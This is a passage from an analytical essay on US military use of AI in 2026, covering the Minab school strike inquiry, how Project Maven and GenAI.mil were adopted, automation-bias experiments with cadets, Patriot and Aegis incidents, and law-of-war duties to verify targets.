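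Cohen also found that the military had not finished its ordinary review of the strike. Analysts normally assess the damage in three stages. They completed the first two within a week, and the results indicated that the United States had hit the school. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, which brings together all the relevant images and intelligence. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace this stage, and that Central Command needed more time because the failures went back years. But Cohen's sources said that both could have gone ahead at once. They also said that Central Command had restricted access to interviews that might have helped officers still planning strikes avoid the same mistake.

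President Trump has said he doubts anyone will ever establish what happened. In May, Cooper acknowledged that the inquiry "correlated" the strike on the school with an American missile (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). In a July letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), a group of senators demanded the full report and a plan to prevent a repetition.

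A United Nations fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion in September. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes its finding of "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that American forces had aimed at the building, rejecting the idea that a missile meant for the base had gone astray, and that they had been reckless in not verifying what the building was. Anzalone writes for Antiwar.com, which campaigns against such wars, but *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, from the Associated Press, confirms the main finding and adds that the same report accuses Tehran of crimes against humanity.

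The mission's point about aim matters for any explanation that involves AI. If the missiles hit the building they were meant to hit, better guidance would not have saved the children, because the headquarters had already misidentified the building.

### What would show that AI caused the mistake?

O'Connor writes that press reports, citing US officials, blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and an over-reliance on AI. The first two claims come with some detail about what went wrong, but the third does not, and other officials contradict it. The officials who spoke to The New York Times thought new technology was an unlikely cause and suspected ordinary human error. A former senior defence official warned The Washington Post against assuming that Maven was involved, and would have been surprised if the site had not already been on a target list.

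Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that a human makes the final decision. Neither statement rules out a software error. The public cannot see the military records that would settle the question, and Amodei's remark suggests a supplier may not know how a headquarters uses its model.

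Five explanations are possible, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | Record that would support it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | The entry that planners used, with its date | Several officials describe outdated data |
| A lost correction | The analyst's note and a list of who received it | One official described the discovery |
| Haste | A log of the warnings and who dismissed them | CNN's sources described ignored warnings |
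| Poor human review | The images and reports that reviewers opened | Almost nothing |
| Maven or Claude | A log showing that the software proposed the school, moved it up the list or left out a warning | Nothing specific to the school |

The best test would be to repeat the planning with the same data but without the AI. If the school was still among the first day's targets, the mistake probably did not require AI. If it dropped far down the list, the software's ranking would be a much more likely cause. Investigators would need to know what the database contained that day and which version of the software was running.

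Even that test could miss an indirect effect. Suppose the school's entry was already wrong, but AI let the headquarters process ten times as many targets with the same number of analysts. The software would have made no error about the school, but it would have contributed to the failure to recheck the entry. Three people familiar with the vetting process told The Washington Post that the campaign's speed and scale may have kept older targets from being rechecked.

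A second case suggests that the records needed to measure AI's effect on errors may not exist. In February 2024, an American airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior US official said at the time that the strikes had used AI, and the military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. When Airwars and The Independent investigated, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in a particular strike. If so, the military cannot compare the error rates of strikes with and without AI, which makes it hard to test either its claims that the software improves accuracy or its critics' claims.

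The essay *Kill Chain*, published by Artificial Bureaucracy, notes that within days of the Minab strike the press had focused on whether Claude had chosen the school. The question was reasonable, but even if Claude had not chosen it, other parts of the system could still have been at fault. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, has long said that the biggest difficulty is supplying a model with current and accurate data.

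AI might even have caught the mistake, since the school's play area had been visible on Google Earth for years. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, describes a proposal to have software compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. An alert would have helped only if commanders had acted on it, and they reportedly bypassed the warnings they already had. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, so they do not get them. He also warned that AI could repeat old mistakes faster if it merely copied existing military tasks.

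The arithmetic supports his warning. If a headquarters strikes 100 targets a day and 1% are mistakes, it makes one mistake a day. If AI halves the error rate but the headquarters now strikes 1,000 targets a day, it makes five, so more people die by mistake even though the software is more accurate. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September said that human approval might not be enough to keep control of such decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

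### Did more strikes achieve more?

Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force quotes Cooper's claim, in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, that the United States met its military objectives in less than 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. Hitting 13,000 targets must have destroyed a good deal of equipment and many buildings, but how much this weakened Iran depends on what American forces hit and how quickly Iran could replace it.

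Six weeks into the ceasefire that followed the first campaign, US intelligence found that Iran was rebuilding its forces faster than American officials had expected and might fully restore its drone programme in as little as six months. AlterNet's *Intel community debunks Trump commander's sworn testimony on Iran* takes this from CNN, which cited anonymous sources.

By July, Cooper had reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that his list of targets was mostly exhausted. Israel's air force had run out of targets in earlier wars in Gaza, and in 2019 the military set up a directorate to produce more. A faster headquarters can reach the end of its list sooner. It must then find new targets, which may matter less than the first ones, or strike the same places again.

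The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in August the heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force, along with commanders responsible for other regions, warned Hegseth that prolonged large-scale operations against Iran were unsustainable. They worried about having too little left to meet threats elsewhere. Software can make targets easier to find, but it does not replenish the missiles used to hit them. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers were risking the Strait of Hormuz.

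*A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* (Turse, 2026) argues that the war had achieved none of its stated aims by June. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, gave O'Connor a possible explanation. He said that leaders had confused the speed and scale of their strikes with victory, and that targeting systems do not address whether more strikes bring strategic success.

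The Iran war is not good evidence that AI makes a campaign less effective, because nobody knows how Iran would have responded to half as many strikes, or to the same number chosen without AI. Arquilla (2026) complains in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic air power failed "yet again", which suggests that the weakness predates the software. Gaza is similarly hard to interpret. Hamas survived two years of bombing before the ceasefire of October 2025, but it had also survived Israel's slower campaigns.

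Some of AI's benefits in Iran may have had little to do with the number of targets. Brennan reports that, according to the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, AI cut the time it took to send threat intelligence to an aircraft's crew from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. He did not publish the measurements, but a warning that arrives half an hour late may be useless to a crew flying towards an air defence battery.

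## Why did the way AI was adopted surprise staff officers?

Nobody appears to have surveyed staff officers on whether the spread of AI surprised them. Lushenko's 2023 surveys measured how far officers would trust an imagined technology, not what they expected to happen. The evidence of surprise is therefore indirect. It consists of people who changed their minds about AI and forecasts that turned out wrong. Most of it comes from people who ran programmes, who were easier for journalists to find than the majors who used the software.

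### Doubters who changed their minds

According to *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026), Drew Cukor, Maven's first chief, thought it would take twenty years to remake the US military around AI. Nine years after he started, every combatant command was using Maven. His forecast covered the whole military, not just one program, so it may still prove right, but he evidently expected a slow start. Progress was slow for the first five years, and he met a good deal of resistance.

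Some of the resistance came from users. In 2017 Maven's team sent its first algorithms to special operators in Somalia. The software analyzed each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and the operators soon disconnected it. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, quotes her remark that it "may as well have been in a closet". The team then sent someone who knew the analysts' work to sit with them and adjust the software. During a live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom no human had noticed. Manson told Tech Policy Press that even the person promoting Maven there had thought it would never work. One success was little reason to change one's mind, though, because the software's detections were still wrong more than half the time.

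Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, saw opinions change more gradually. She described the command's software trials in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), the transcript of a public discussion that September. Every 90 days, users tried new versions and told the engineers what was wrong with them. One user called a program "the worst software tool I've ever used in my life". Moore said that after a year of revisions, people who had hated a tool might say it saved them time. She didn't say how many did, and such trials are designed to find and fix the tools people hate.

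The most senior convert was Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth. Kraus writes that a "pointed skeptic" of Maven took over the agency that had absorbed much of its work in 2022, and was fully convinced of its value within a few years. Kraus does not name him, but the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *Whitworth takes helm of NGA* (2022) records that Whitworth became its director on 3 June that year.

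Around the end of 2024, Whitworth defended Maven in a public interview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*. He said it had made the search for targets faster and more complete, had pleased the four-star commanders who used it, and that "this isn't an experiment". He thought it was popular because anyone could use it, "not just people on the intel side". *Vice Admiral Frank D. “Trey” Whitworth, USN (Ret.)*, a biography from BENS, the business group where he is now a fellow, credits him with taking Maven into every service and combatant command.

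Neither Kraus nor the interview explains what Whitworth had doubted or what convinced him. He took charge while American staff were using Maven to help Ukraine, so he may have seen better results than earlier critics had. He had also become responsible for the programme, and directors rarely criticise their agency's best-known product in public. His change of mind shows that a senior intelligence officer came to believe Maven worked better than he had expected, but it does not show how well Maven worked.

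Demand also outgrew the agency's computing power. In Breaking Defense's *‘Success begets challenges’*, Whitworth complained that the number of models and detections was "way up" while computing power had stayed at its 2017 level, and the system was already slowing down. The people who paid for the computers may not have expected so many users, or may have expected them but lacked the money.

In August 2025, Stiles and Netessine (2025) wrote in *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*, a study from the Wharton business school, that introducing generative AI across the Pentagon would take years. Four months later the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil to its whole workforce, and by September 2026 the site had more than two million users in a week. Stiles and Netessine were thinking of a thorough change in how the department works, which a website does not bring about, but access came far sooner than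 a reader of their study would have expected.

### Five expectations and what happened

"Surprise" here covers five separate differences between what many people expected and what happened.

| | Common expectation | Outcome | Who had foreseen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where AI arrived | Autonomous weapons | Headquarters | Goldfarb and Lindsay; Bob Work in part |
| Who drove it | Procurement officials, slowly | Commanders and users, with formal procurement later | Cukor and Palantir, who planned for it |
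| What it did | Make or propose decisions | Mostly sort information and draft documents | Goldfarb and Lindsay; Jensen and Tadross |
| What it left alone | Staffs would shrink or reorganise | The numbered staff sections remain | Jensen and Tadross |
| When | After testing and training | In war, before standard courses existed | Cukor, who wanted it that way |

Bob Work was partly right about where AI would arrive. He told Manson he wanted two kinds of autonomy. "Autonomy at rest" meant software that finds targets and matches them with weapons, which is roughly what Maven became. "Autonomy on the move" meant robots crossing the front line first. He expected both, but autonomy at rest spread much faster.

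Engineering problems partly explain why. Maven's team tried to adapt its algorithms so that drone boats could recognise Chinese warships, but sea spray on a lens could make the software lose track of a ship. The team also had trouble fitting the algorithms to many different commercial drones, whose makers thought their own software was good enough. An analyst in a headquarters can look again when a label flickers on a screen, but nobody can check a drone's identifications for it once an enemy has jammed its radio link.

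But people were right to expect autonomous weapons, which may arrive only a few years after AI in headquarters. Manson reports that the United States has been developing an aerial drone and an armed jet ski that could select and attack targets on their own, though she said in March 2026 that they were not quite ready. According to Kraus, the Pentagon's latest budget request includes $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, almost as much as the $58.5 billion for command and control with AI.

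Maven began at the top. A colleague of Cukor's paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video, and the demonstration impressed Work, who approved the project. But the services showed little interest, so the team turned to commanders it already knew, including one in Somalia, where a failure would upset fewer people. Cukor had seen this approach succeed in 2011, when he helped bring Palantir's data software to Afghanistan and it had 250 users within eight weeks. Palantir chose to win over people on the front line as well as senior officers.

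*AI on the Frontline*, a memo from Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania research centre, lists four ways AI reaches forces: approved programmes, exercises, unofficial "shadow" use from below, and updates made in the theatre of war. Maven has reached forces in at least three of these ways. Adoption depended more on willing commanders and users in its first eight or nine years than it has since the Pentagon's orders of early 2026.

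The scholars who expected AI to make prediction easy while judgement stayed hard were mostly right about what it did. The captains at Fort Polk wrote for the Modern War Institute that "the machine did not invent the tactical concept" but put their spoken plan into the Army's format. However, this was partly because the brigade chose to use it that way. Sorting and drafting are the most common uses so far, but software can also generate courses of action, as it did in the Air Force's experiments.

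The old staff sections have changed least. V Corps, an Army headquarters, is putting AI into its existing structure. It wants to continue integrating the software "across all of our staff sections", according to *The Brain of the Battlefield* from DVIDS, the US military's media service. Jensen argued against that structure in The Conversation, citing the "Graveyard of Command Posts" in Ukraine, where static headquarters became easy targets for missiles and drones. But the case for replacing the sections also assumes, among other things, that language models as people now use them are suitable for military planning, an assumption Military Strategy Magazine singled out.

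Jensen and Tadross had warned in 2023 that organisations might take a generation to adapt, so the sections' survival fits at least one of Jensen's forecasts. Armies also fitted earlier inventions into existing roles. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight*, published by the Army War College, describes how armies first assigned tanks to the infantry, where they advanced at walking pace, and limited aircraft to reconnaissance because commanders doubted that aircraft could attack. If AI follows the same course, the sections may have survived only the first stage. The comparison cannot show how long that stage will last or whether a better structure exists.

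Timing is the clearest difference. Mike Clowser, who led the plan for Maven training, said in the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* that the system was "being fielded so fast" that training had to follow as quickly as possible. When a week-long course for instructors ended on 27 February 2026, senior instructors still had to develop a standard eight hours of operator training. The war with Iran began the next morning. AFCEA, a military communications association, quotes an official who said the Army was adding Maven to its staff college to familiarize captains and majors with it. Central Command had already used the system for years, so its staff were not necessarily beginners.

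Cukor had intended this order of events, though a major who first used Maven during a war probably experienced it as an accident. Cukor sent barely tested systems into live wars because he thought the military could improve them, and teach a new generation to trust them, only by using them before they were ready. Alex Miller, the chief technology officer to the Army's chief of staff, made a milder version of this argument alongside Moore, saying that units in Afghanistan had always moved faster because they were closer to the problem.

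### Secrecy and the debate about killer robots

A full explanation has to cover both what people expected and how AI actually spread. Secrecy and a public debate about autonomous weapons could have misled people, but they don't explain why a headquarters would adopt software.

The military kept much about Maven secret. According to Kraus, the government has refused reporters' requests for records about the project since shortly after the 2018 protests at Google, and the budget is classified. Officials said publicly that Maven had nothing to do with targeting, but Manson concluded from her interviews that Cukor and his backers had intended it for targeting from the start. An officer who believed the official account would have expected a tool for drone analysts, and might well have been surprised to find it in the operations section.

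Secrecy does not seem to have been the main cause, since people with access were surprised too. Whitworth was a career intelligence officer who presumably had better access than most, and the man promoting Maven in Somalia knew exactly what it did, yet both expected it to do badly. Secrecy also does not explain surprise at the spread of chatbots, which officers could try at home. It probably did more to stop outsiders from correcting their expectations later. Jon Bateman worked for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff when Maven began and received a briefing on it, yet in March 2026 he said he was not sure how the military was using AI in Iran.

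The debate about autonomous weapons is easier to document. Diplomats at the United Nations have discussed such weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on what "autonomy" means. In *Guns Don't Kill People…And Neither Do Robots (Yet)*, another review of Manson's book, Pollard observes that films such as *The Terminator* make these weapons easy to dramatise, while Maven is harder to define. Lindsay's article *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* quotes ChatGPT on the military uses of AI, and the answer begins with autonomous drones and vehicles before moving on to command systems and logistics. One answer proves little, but a model trained on public writing tends to repeat that writing's emphasis.

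Manson thinks the deeper problem was that people argued without concrete examples. Jack Shanahan, Maven's first director, drew a similar contrast in October 2025, calling the reality "far less cinematic and far more useful" (*Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan on AI, the Pentagon & Why It Matters Here*, Sandhills Sentinel).

However, staff officers do not get all their ideas from films or the United Nations, and official strategies had stressed intelligence work. A researcher could test this explanation by counting what military colleges assigned and what professional journals published between 2017 and 2022. If most of it concerned weapons, the debate probably misled officers as well as the public. If most of it concerned intelligence and planning, officers had the right information and their surprise must have another cause. King's list of scholarly books and articles about a coming revolution in autonomous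 weapons does not show what officers read.

### Paperwork, commercial software and a few generals

Headquarters staffs did so much clerical work that they had a strong reason to want better software. During the seizure of Kandahar airport in Afghanistan, soon after the attacks of September 2001, Cukor kept the names of al-Qaeda targets in Excel and drew the links between people in PowerPoint. He and a young Marine also carried a computer server there, but it was most useful as a heater. An Army artillery officer told Manson, "We've killed more people on Office than you'd ever imagine." Because records were poor, American forces raided one location at least 20 times, as Palantir's software revealed after units began using it a decade after Kandahar.

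If paperwork drives adoption, the sections with the most of it should adopt AI first and value it most. Stiles and Netessine offer some support for this. The people they consulted rated generative AI as highly valuable in intelligence, logistics and administration but only moderately valuable in command and combat. These ratings are opinions, and the study does not report how many people gave them. Better evidence would show whether sections that spend more hours on documents also use the software more.

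Commercial technology helps explain why staffs adopted AI when they did. Paperwork cannot explain the timing, because staffs had been overloaded with it for decades. In 2017 Maven's team had to fit its algorithms onto old, separate military computers, and Manson thinks cloud computing would make the same job much easier now. Chatbots needed even less preparation. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025, Pentagon employees spent several days using it on military computers, which connected to servers in China. They did this without a program of record or a general's backing, and presumably without permission.

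That episode is good evidence that some people will adopt a convenient tool without a sponsor. The jump in users after GenAI.mil opened is further evidence, although by then the Pentagon's leaders were also urging people to use AI. Comparing offices whose leaders promoted the site with offices whose leaders ignored it could separate the two effects. If use rose equally in both, convenience was enough. Maven needed years of joint work by soldiers and engineers, so convenience explains the adoption of the chatbots better than that of Maven's map.

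Maven's early spread is consistent with sponsorship by commanders, since it followed General Kurilla from one command to another. Manson names Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, as a second sponsor, who has called summits on AI and pressed companies to do more. War Room (2026), the Army War College's online journal, carries an interview with Joe O'Callaghan, the artilleryman who helped shape Maven, and introduces it partly as a discussion of the kind of leaders such work requires.

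The best test of whether a sponsoring general mattered more than the software would be whether use falls under an indifferent successor. The XVIII Airborne Corps kept using Maven after Kurilla left, but his successor was also enthusiastic, so that case does not settle the question. Stories about sponsors also come largely from the sponsors and their allies. Pollard notices a familiar plot in Manson's book, in which visionaries in the field defeat stubborn officials in headquarters. CSET's *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* gives equal weight to people with less rank, arguing that engineers inside units drive change while leaders steer it around institutional obstacles.

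Paperwork and convenient software seem to best explain why so many staffs wanted AI once they could get it. Volunteers started Ukraine's Delta without a general like Kurilla, which suggests that a powerful sponsor helps but isn't essential. Sponsors better explain which American headquarters got Maven first. The debate about weapons probably did more than secrecy to mislead officers about how AI would be adopted, since even insiders were wrong, but this is a guess without a record of what officers expected.

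### The case that there was little to be surprised about

Some evidence suggests that AI has spread less than the user figures imply. In August 2025 Stiles and Netessine described its adoption by commanders and joint headquarters as "disparate or informal", and adoption in every other function they listed as "in-process". Students at the Marine staff college often did not use their AI tool, and NATO's main advocate for Maven complains of resistance from his fellow colonels. An officer who expected armed forces to adopt AI slowly may not be surprised by a headquarters that makes little use of it.

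Bateman pointed out to Manson that critics describe a reckless race to use untested software, while people inside the military describe a clumsy bureaucracy that adopts everything last. Manson answered that both could be true. Some service members she had met were furious at having to lock away their iPhones each morning and work on something less sophisticated. In 2025 the Pentagon moved its AI office into its research branch, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* warned that this would signal that AI was not ready for wide use. The warning proved too pessimistic about the numbers, given how many people gained access over the next year.

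A narrower objection, that AI took hold in targeting and stalled elsewhere, goes too far. Croxton reports that Maven has spread to routine staff work, and War Room adds disaster relief. But the evidence for regular use outside targeting is much thinner than the evidence for targeting. Croxton's source is the official in charge of the Pentagon's AI, and a list of uses does not show how much AI is used for each.

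Hindsight may also make the outcome look more surprising than it was. Pollard thinks Manson risks overstating how much AI changes war, since armed forces have always used technology to kill more efficiently. Someone had also foreseen each of the five outcomes, even if only the people who planned it. By contrast, nobody Manson had spoken to foresaw that drones in Ukraine would trail fibre-optic cables to avoid jamming.

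However, finding someone who was right about any given point is not very impressive. If 100 forecasters tossed a coin for each of five yes-or-no questions, about 50 would be right on any single question and about three would be right on all five. The people credited here were not guessing at random, but none of them predicted all five outcomes, and an officer in 2018 had no way of knowing whom to believe on which point.

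Officers may also misremember what they expected. Those who now recall expecting killer robots may be remembering films, and those who say they always knew AI would end up writing annexes may be giving themselves too much credit. Only forecasts that people wrote down at the time can settle what they expected, and the military could start collecting some now. A staff college could ask this year's majors whether they agree with Jensen and Strohmeyer's forecast about AI agents and what they expect their own section to look like in 2030, then ask them again when they are colonels.

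## Do officers check what the machine proposes?

In official descriptions of military AI, a person nearly always makes the decision. This protects against the software's errors only if the person can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. An officer can err by accepting a wrong recommendation or by rejecting a right one.

### Too much trust and too little

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too much. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, such as confirming that a farm trailer is a gun because the software labelled it one. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The problem is older than AI. The British Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters because its managers believed a faulty accounting program, though it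 was very unlikely that so many were thieves.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is better than one's own judgement. A headquarters can suffer from both aversion and over-reliance, because it has many people doing different tasks. An analyst at four in the morning may accept every box the model draws, while an operations officer who once found a made-up phase line in the software's output ignores its correct warning about a road. The same person can also make both mistakes with one system. Commanders may have done so before the strike on Minab, if they trusted a target entry and dismissed the warning attached to it. Telling everyone to be more sceptical could reduce over-reliance but increase aversion.

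### What 236 West Point cadets did

Lushenko had asked officers how far they would trust an imagined system. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, instead measured what people did with advice. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. The public sample came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults that Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*.

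Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had to compare the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and only seven or ten seconds per round.

In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. They were told that the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser had either completed extensive testing and training or was still going through it. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They measured automation bias only in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

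| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds where it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row, the most useful, shows that when the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about one time in twelve and members of the public nearly one time in five.

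The experiment provides little evidence about algorithm aversion because, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in a first answer. They interpret the last row as aversion and conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. The cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was probably right in about 258. If they had rejected it in 229 of those, they would have ignored right advice almost nine times out of ten. A less worrying explanation is that the count probably includes many cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

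Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when they believed the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when they did not. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to them, and the public hardly responded to either factor. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but it could not help the cadets because the "well tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. A headquarters that teaches officers to rely on such labels has to make sure that the labels are true and apply to the task at hand. Probasco and colleagues warn that when a chatbot seems like a human companion, users are tempted to try it on tasks it hasn't been tested for.

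The experiment did not vary the stakes or whether the software explained its advice. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people became more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose, which would suggest more aversion in war. A review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs make users verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. A dated photograph of a building may therefore be more useful than a paragraph on why the software ranked it first.

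Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI helped the cadets, though they say they cannot prove it. Knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice in their analysis, which is some reason to doubt that explanation. The cadets were also much better at the task. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill is probably not the whole explanation. The three years between the surveys, during which chatbots became common, may also have mattered.

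Cadets are an imperfect substitute for staff officers. They were about 22 years old, they volunteered in return for a tiny amount of course credit, and more than half of those invited did not complete the survey. Michael Horowitz said in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The task did not account for rank or exhaustion, and participants could not make errors of omission. Checking a forty-page annex is also harder than comparing three features of an aircraft. The story of the War College team that defended a flawed plan because "the machine said it was okay" is only an anecdote, but it involves officers working on an actual plan.

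### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army and Navy have faced a similar problem for decades with their automated air defences, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. With both, people can either approve each shot or supervise while the system fires. According to a 2024 study by Kahn and colleagues, the two services used these similar systems very differently.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, since a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics later said training had relied on rote drills rather than judgement. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two, it misidentified allied aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person had confirmed the wrong identification.

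Breaking Defense reports that two of 11 Patriot launches brought down allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Before the second shootdown, the Army had introduced measures to put people firmly in control. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

The crews also had very few real threats to find. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites an official review that counted 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days but only nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have countered. If a system detected all nine attacks but mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms, and nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. A headquarters searching thousands of buildings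 for a few rocket launchers has the same problem.

The Navy preferred to have people make the decisions. Several qualified sailors took part in identifying each aircraft, and a 1991 training manual warned that the equipment might malfunction. But in 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes had shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing. The crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported that it was military and descending.

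Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin say the crew rejected the system's output, and they treat the case as an example of harmful aversion. According to the 2024 study, the crew did not seem to recognise the information. Failing to recognise information is a different mistake from rejecting it, because people can misread a display they trust.

These cases show that human approval can fail under either approach, but there are too few to show which is safer. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) offers a rival explanation, attributing such accidents to flaws in how the military buys and develops software. In one Patriot accident, the computer tracked missiles less precisely because it had been running for a long time. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer that long without restarting it. More careful operators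 might not have noticed the fault. Ding's explanation fits well with the Maven team's practice of having engineers work alongside soldiers.

### How many errors get past the reviewers?

The number of wrong recommendations that pass review depends on three things: how many recommendations the software makes, how often it is right, and how often reviewers catch its errors. If N is the number of recommendations, p the share that are right and c the share of errors that reviewers catch, then

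wrong recommendations that pass = N × (1 − p) × (1 − c).

All the numbers in this table are assumptions, not measurements from a real headquarters.

| Recommendations (N) | Share right (p) | Share of errors caught (c) | Wrong recommendations that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 80% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 50% | 25 |
| 5,000 | 95% | 50% | 125 |
| 5,000 | 99.6% | 50% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 20% | 8 |

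In the first row, the software makes 50 errors and reviewers catch 40, so 10 pass. If rushed reviewers catch only half, 25 pass. If the headquarters also handles five times as many recommendations, 125 pass, and the software would have to be right 99.6% of the time to reduce that to 10.

Reviewers are likely to rush at that volume. Twenty people working round the clock could spend an average of 28.8 minutes on each case if there were 1,000 a day, but only 5.8 minutes if there were 5,000. If each person worked one eight-hour shift a day, those figures would fall to 9.6 and 1.9 minutes.

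The last row shows why better software may help less than expected. Kahn and colleagues cite David Lyell and Enrico Coiera's review of earlier experiments, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has seen 99 good recommendations in a row may not look hard at the next one. If p rises from 95% to 99% but c falls from 80% to 20%, the software makes a fifth as many errors, but the number that officers miss falls only from ten to eight per 1,000 recommendations.

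A second reviewer helps only if the two work independently. In the first row, a second reviewer who also catches 80% of the remaining errors would reduce the ten to two, but one who signs just because the first did would leave all ten.

The formula counts only the wrong recommendations that reviewers accept. If reviewers also reject a tenth of the 950 correct ones, the headquarters loses 95 good recommendations, some of which may have been warnings. The formula also leaves out anything the software failed to mention, and omissions were the most common fault in the mission analyses that language models wrote for *MA-Bench*.

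### What the law of war requires of planners

The law of war makes people responsible for checking targets, whatever software they use. The main treaty rule is Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. It applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so it can cover a staff officer who prepares a target as well as the commander who approves it.

Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimize civilian harm, and they may not attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, they must cancel or suspend the attack. The United States has signed but not ratified the protocol, though its own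 law of war manual also requires feasible precautions to protect civilians.

"Feasible" roughly means practically possible in the circumstances. A crew with seconds before a missile lands can check less than a staff that has been preparing a target for weeks. A headquarters probably cannot excuse a poor check by citing a time shortage it created itself, at least if it could have postponed the strike. Software can help staff meet the duty to verify targets, for example by finding a recent image, but a high score from a model does not by itself show that anyone verified the target.

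These treaty duties do not appear to have changed in 2026. In June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which calls for faster adoption of AI but requires AI systems to comply with applicable law. American targeting doctrine, which is guidance rather than law, may have changed. The Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026) relayed a Western press report that people initiate actions under current rules, but that a revised version foresees a possible move to AI initiating them under human control. This is weak evidence without the original report or the revised doctrine.

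### Why Directive 3000.09 mostly leaves out Maven

The Pentagon's best-known policy on human control is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator".

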